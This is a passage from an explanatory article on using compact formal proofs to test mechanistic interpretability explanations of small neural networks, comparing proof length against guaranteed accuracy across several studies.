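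3. Check the four combinations of "same" and "different". If s and t are both 0, the output is 0, "match". If only one is 0, the output is 0.01 times the other, "no match". If neither is 0, the expression inside the ReLU equals 0.01(s + t) minus twice the smaller sum. This is at most 0.18 − 2, so the output is 0, "match".

The network is therefore right on all 10,000 inputs. The proof takes 204 steps, and the last step covers 8,100 inputs. Here is how this proof compares with proofs that use other variables.

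| How the proof describes each pair | Steps | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both digits in full (brute force) | 10,000 | 100% |
| Size of the difference, 0 to 9 | 300 | 100% |
| "Same", "first larger" or "second larger" | 209 | 100% |
| "Same" or "different" | 204 | 100% |
| "Same" or "different", with cruder algebra | 204 | 1% |

The three-valued version checks nine combinations instead of four, and the five extra checks don't improve the bound. Surplus values therefore make the proof longer, but they don't lower IIA.

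The last row shows how a coarse variable can weaken the bound. Suppose we bound |s − t| and s + t separately, overlooking that they vary together. If both pairs differ, |s − t| could be as high as 8 and 0.99(s + t) as low as 1.98, so we cannot rule out a wrong answer. The same problem arises if only one pair differs, so we can guarantee the right answer only for the 100 inputs where both pairs are equal. To restore the bound, we must either account for how |s − t| and s + t vary together or split "different" into nine sizes.

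The proof's length also includes the steps needed to establish the alignment map, because a proof has to start from the weights. Here, 200 of the 204 steps show which inputs produce which values. The rival algorithm compares A₁ with A₃, and its contrived map gives every whole input its own code. A proof using that map would have to check every input, so it would be no shorter than brute force.

### The largest of four numbers

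Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. Each model has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. A number's weight is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value, almost regardless of the order of the numbers. The head then copies the result to the output, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

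They tried 102 proof strategies. Apart from brute force, the longest is the *cubic* proof, named for its length, which grows with the cube of how many different numbers there are. It relies on a theorem about weighted averages, which implies that a mixture of wrong numbers is no more misleading than the worst of a set of simpler cases. To prove that a model is right about 5, 17, 40, 23, we need to check only sequences with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value, such as 5, 5, 40, 23 and 17, 17, 40, 23. The last number needs separate treatment because the model gives its answer at that position. The proof also assumes the worst about the order of the numbers instead of testing each order.

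The other 100 strategies treat all numbers far enough below the largest as a single case. For example, if the largest is 40 and the required gap is 10, the proof assumes the worst case for all numbers up to 30. It counts any input that contains a number strictly between 30 and 40 as an error.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
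| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Groups small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also avoids multiplying out the head's attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

The savings are larger for longer inputs. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

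Shorter proofs generally use more of the explanation, but their bounds are looser. To measure how much a proof leaves unexplained, Gross and colleagues count the free parameters that someone would still have to fill in by observation. They count about a billion for the brute-force proof, 16,000 for the cubic proof and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter ones. They attribute the looser bounds to compressing the model, which loses information unless the compressed description is exact.

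Among proofs of the same kind, however, a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. Many of the shorter proofs assume that the head's score for a number depends only on the number's size. Models that fitted this approximation better tended to have higher guaranteed accuracy.

A proof that groups the small numbers together takes about 94% less work than the cubic proof, but the accuracy it guarantees is 25 percentage points lower. The method measures both quantities, but someone still has to decide how much tightness to give up for a shorter proof, just as someone had to decide how many values a variable should have after seeing the fidelity curve.

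### Small errors that add up

The shorter proofs give loose bounds mainly because small unexplained errors accumulate. The head's score for a number comes from multiplying four matrices, and it rises by about 7 each time the number increases by 1. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainder looked like noise. In the model they studied most closely, this noise could change the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85, or about a quarter of the rise from one number to the next.

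But finding the limit of 1.85 required multiplying the matrices out, which the shortest proofs avoid. If we measure only the overall size of the noise in each matrix and assume that it combines in the worst possible way, the limit is 2,732. That is about six times the difference in score between 0 and 63, so it guarantees nothing. A better method that also avoids multiplying the matrices gives a limit of 97, or about 14 steps, so we can be sure that the head favours the largest number only if that number is well ahead of the others.

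Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had a similar problem in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, which studies networks that add numbers modulo 59. They explain each neuron as a rectangle under a curve, so that the sum of the neurons approximates the area under it. In their main model, the actual error was 3% to 5%, but a short proof could only establish upper bounds of 48% to 70%. Some of the errors cancel out because the rectangles are too dense in one region and too sparse in the next, but Yip and colleagues had no quick way to account for this.

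*Guarantees Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of slides by Gross, asks whether we want an explanation of small noise. If we are looking for a proportionate cause, we probably don't, because the noise has almost no effect on the answer. But we can't leave it out of a proof until we have shown that its effect is small, and showing this can be most of the work of writing the proof.

### Comparing two explanations

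*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to test an explanation that relies on coarse-graining. The networks it studies take two of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. Earlier researchers had found that, for each neuron, the rearrangements can be divided into groups called *cosets* whose members all produce nearly the same response. If this were exactly true and explained the whole network, a proof could check just one member of each group.

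Wu and colleagues' own explanation also describes how the neurons' weights fit together. It implies a symmetry that makes every input equivalent, so checking one is enough. They turned each explanation into a proof in the same way:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, find how far its score for the right answer is ahead of the next best.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
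4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

The researchers tested 100 networks. Proofs based on the coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. Proofs based on the researchers' own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time that brute force took. For about half of the networks, however, they guaranteed almost nothing. The researchers found that many of these networks lacked the structure that the explanation describes.

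Earlier researchers had supported the coset explanation with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results still supported it. They also object that causal interventions don't measure simplicity separately from faithfulness. However, they regard a bound of 0% as only weak evidence against an explanation. The coset explanation is right about individual neurons, and their proof may have given a looser bound than necessary.

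### What a short proof can leave out

A proof about accuracy doesn't have to describe each internal variable correctly. Suppose the pair-matching network mistakes 7, 1 for a pair of equal digits. We can count every input whose second pair is 7, 1 as an error and prove an accuracy of 99%, which is the network's true accuracy. The proof doesn't need to describe what happens inside the network on those inputs, although someone trying to understand the mistake would want to know. Gross and colleagues likewise noticed more structure in the head's scores than they used, and remarked that their proof did not require that level of analysis.

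This depends partly on which claim we choose to prove. Their template allows other measures of performance, and one could in principle extend it to prove a lower bound on IIA. That proof would have to cover what happens when we change the internal variables, and would probably be longer.

Proofs differ from proportionality in a more basic way, since they can use facts that are not causes. Gross and colleagues, for example, split a varying quantity into its average and its deviations from the average before taking the worst case. This raised the average guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. The trick works because some quantities vary very little, but it doesn't identify a new cause of the model's answers. In the pair-matching proof, the better algebra raised the bound from 1% to 100% with the same variables.

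The quality of a proof therefore depends partly on the skill of whoever writes it. A loose bound could mean that a variable is too coarse, or only that nobody has found the right inequality. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a nontrivial bound generally has to rest on a causal explanation. That is plausible for large networks, where brute force is impossible, but it doesn't follow that the shortest proof uses the most proportionate variables.

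### Larger models

Until recently, researchers had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a general procedure for constructing one from a *crosscoder*, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses the same features to describe many layers. The proof limits the error at each layer by

new error ≤ K × previous error + error added at this layer

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 and each layer added an error of 0.01, the limit would be above 10 after ten layers.

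Part of the added error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for such interactions on a small story-writing model. When they kept only the strongest feature for each neuron on each input, the model's MLP layers retained about 60% of their performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. The bounds are informative within a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model.

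Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove limits on how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can be from a language model's real activations. The limits cover a whole region of activations around each sentence, including those produced by replacing words with synonyms. In GPT-2, the errors were generally larger in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind lowered its proven limit by about 90% and the number of active features by 81%, so the description became more faithful and more economical. But these proofs treat each layer separately, because current methods cannot follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

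The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the original work on compact proofs, has proposed giving up the guarantee. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains the same number-comparing model by estimating the errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are. This approach also fits proportionality better, because we can assume that an unexplained part doesn't interfere until we find evidence that it does. Without the guarantee, however, the estimate can be too high.

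*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that estimating an untrained network's expected output from its weights can take less computation than running the network on random inputs. For trained networks, ARC's *AlgZoo* provides test cases with 8 to 1,408 parameters, which ARC considers challenging for anyone who hopes to understand a network completely.
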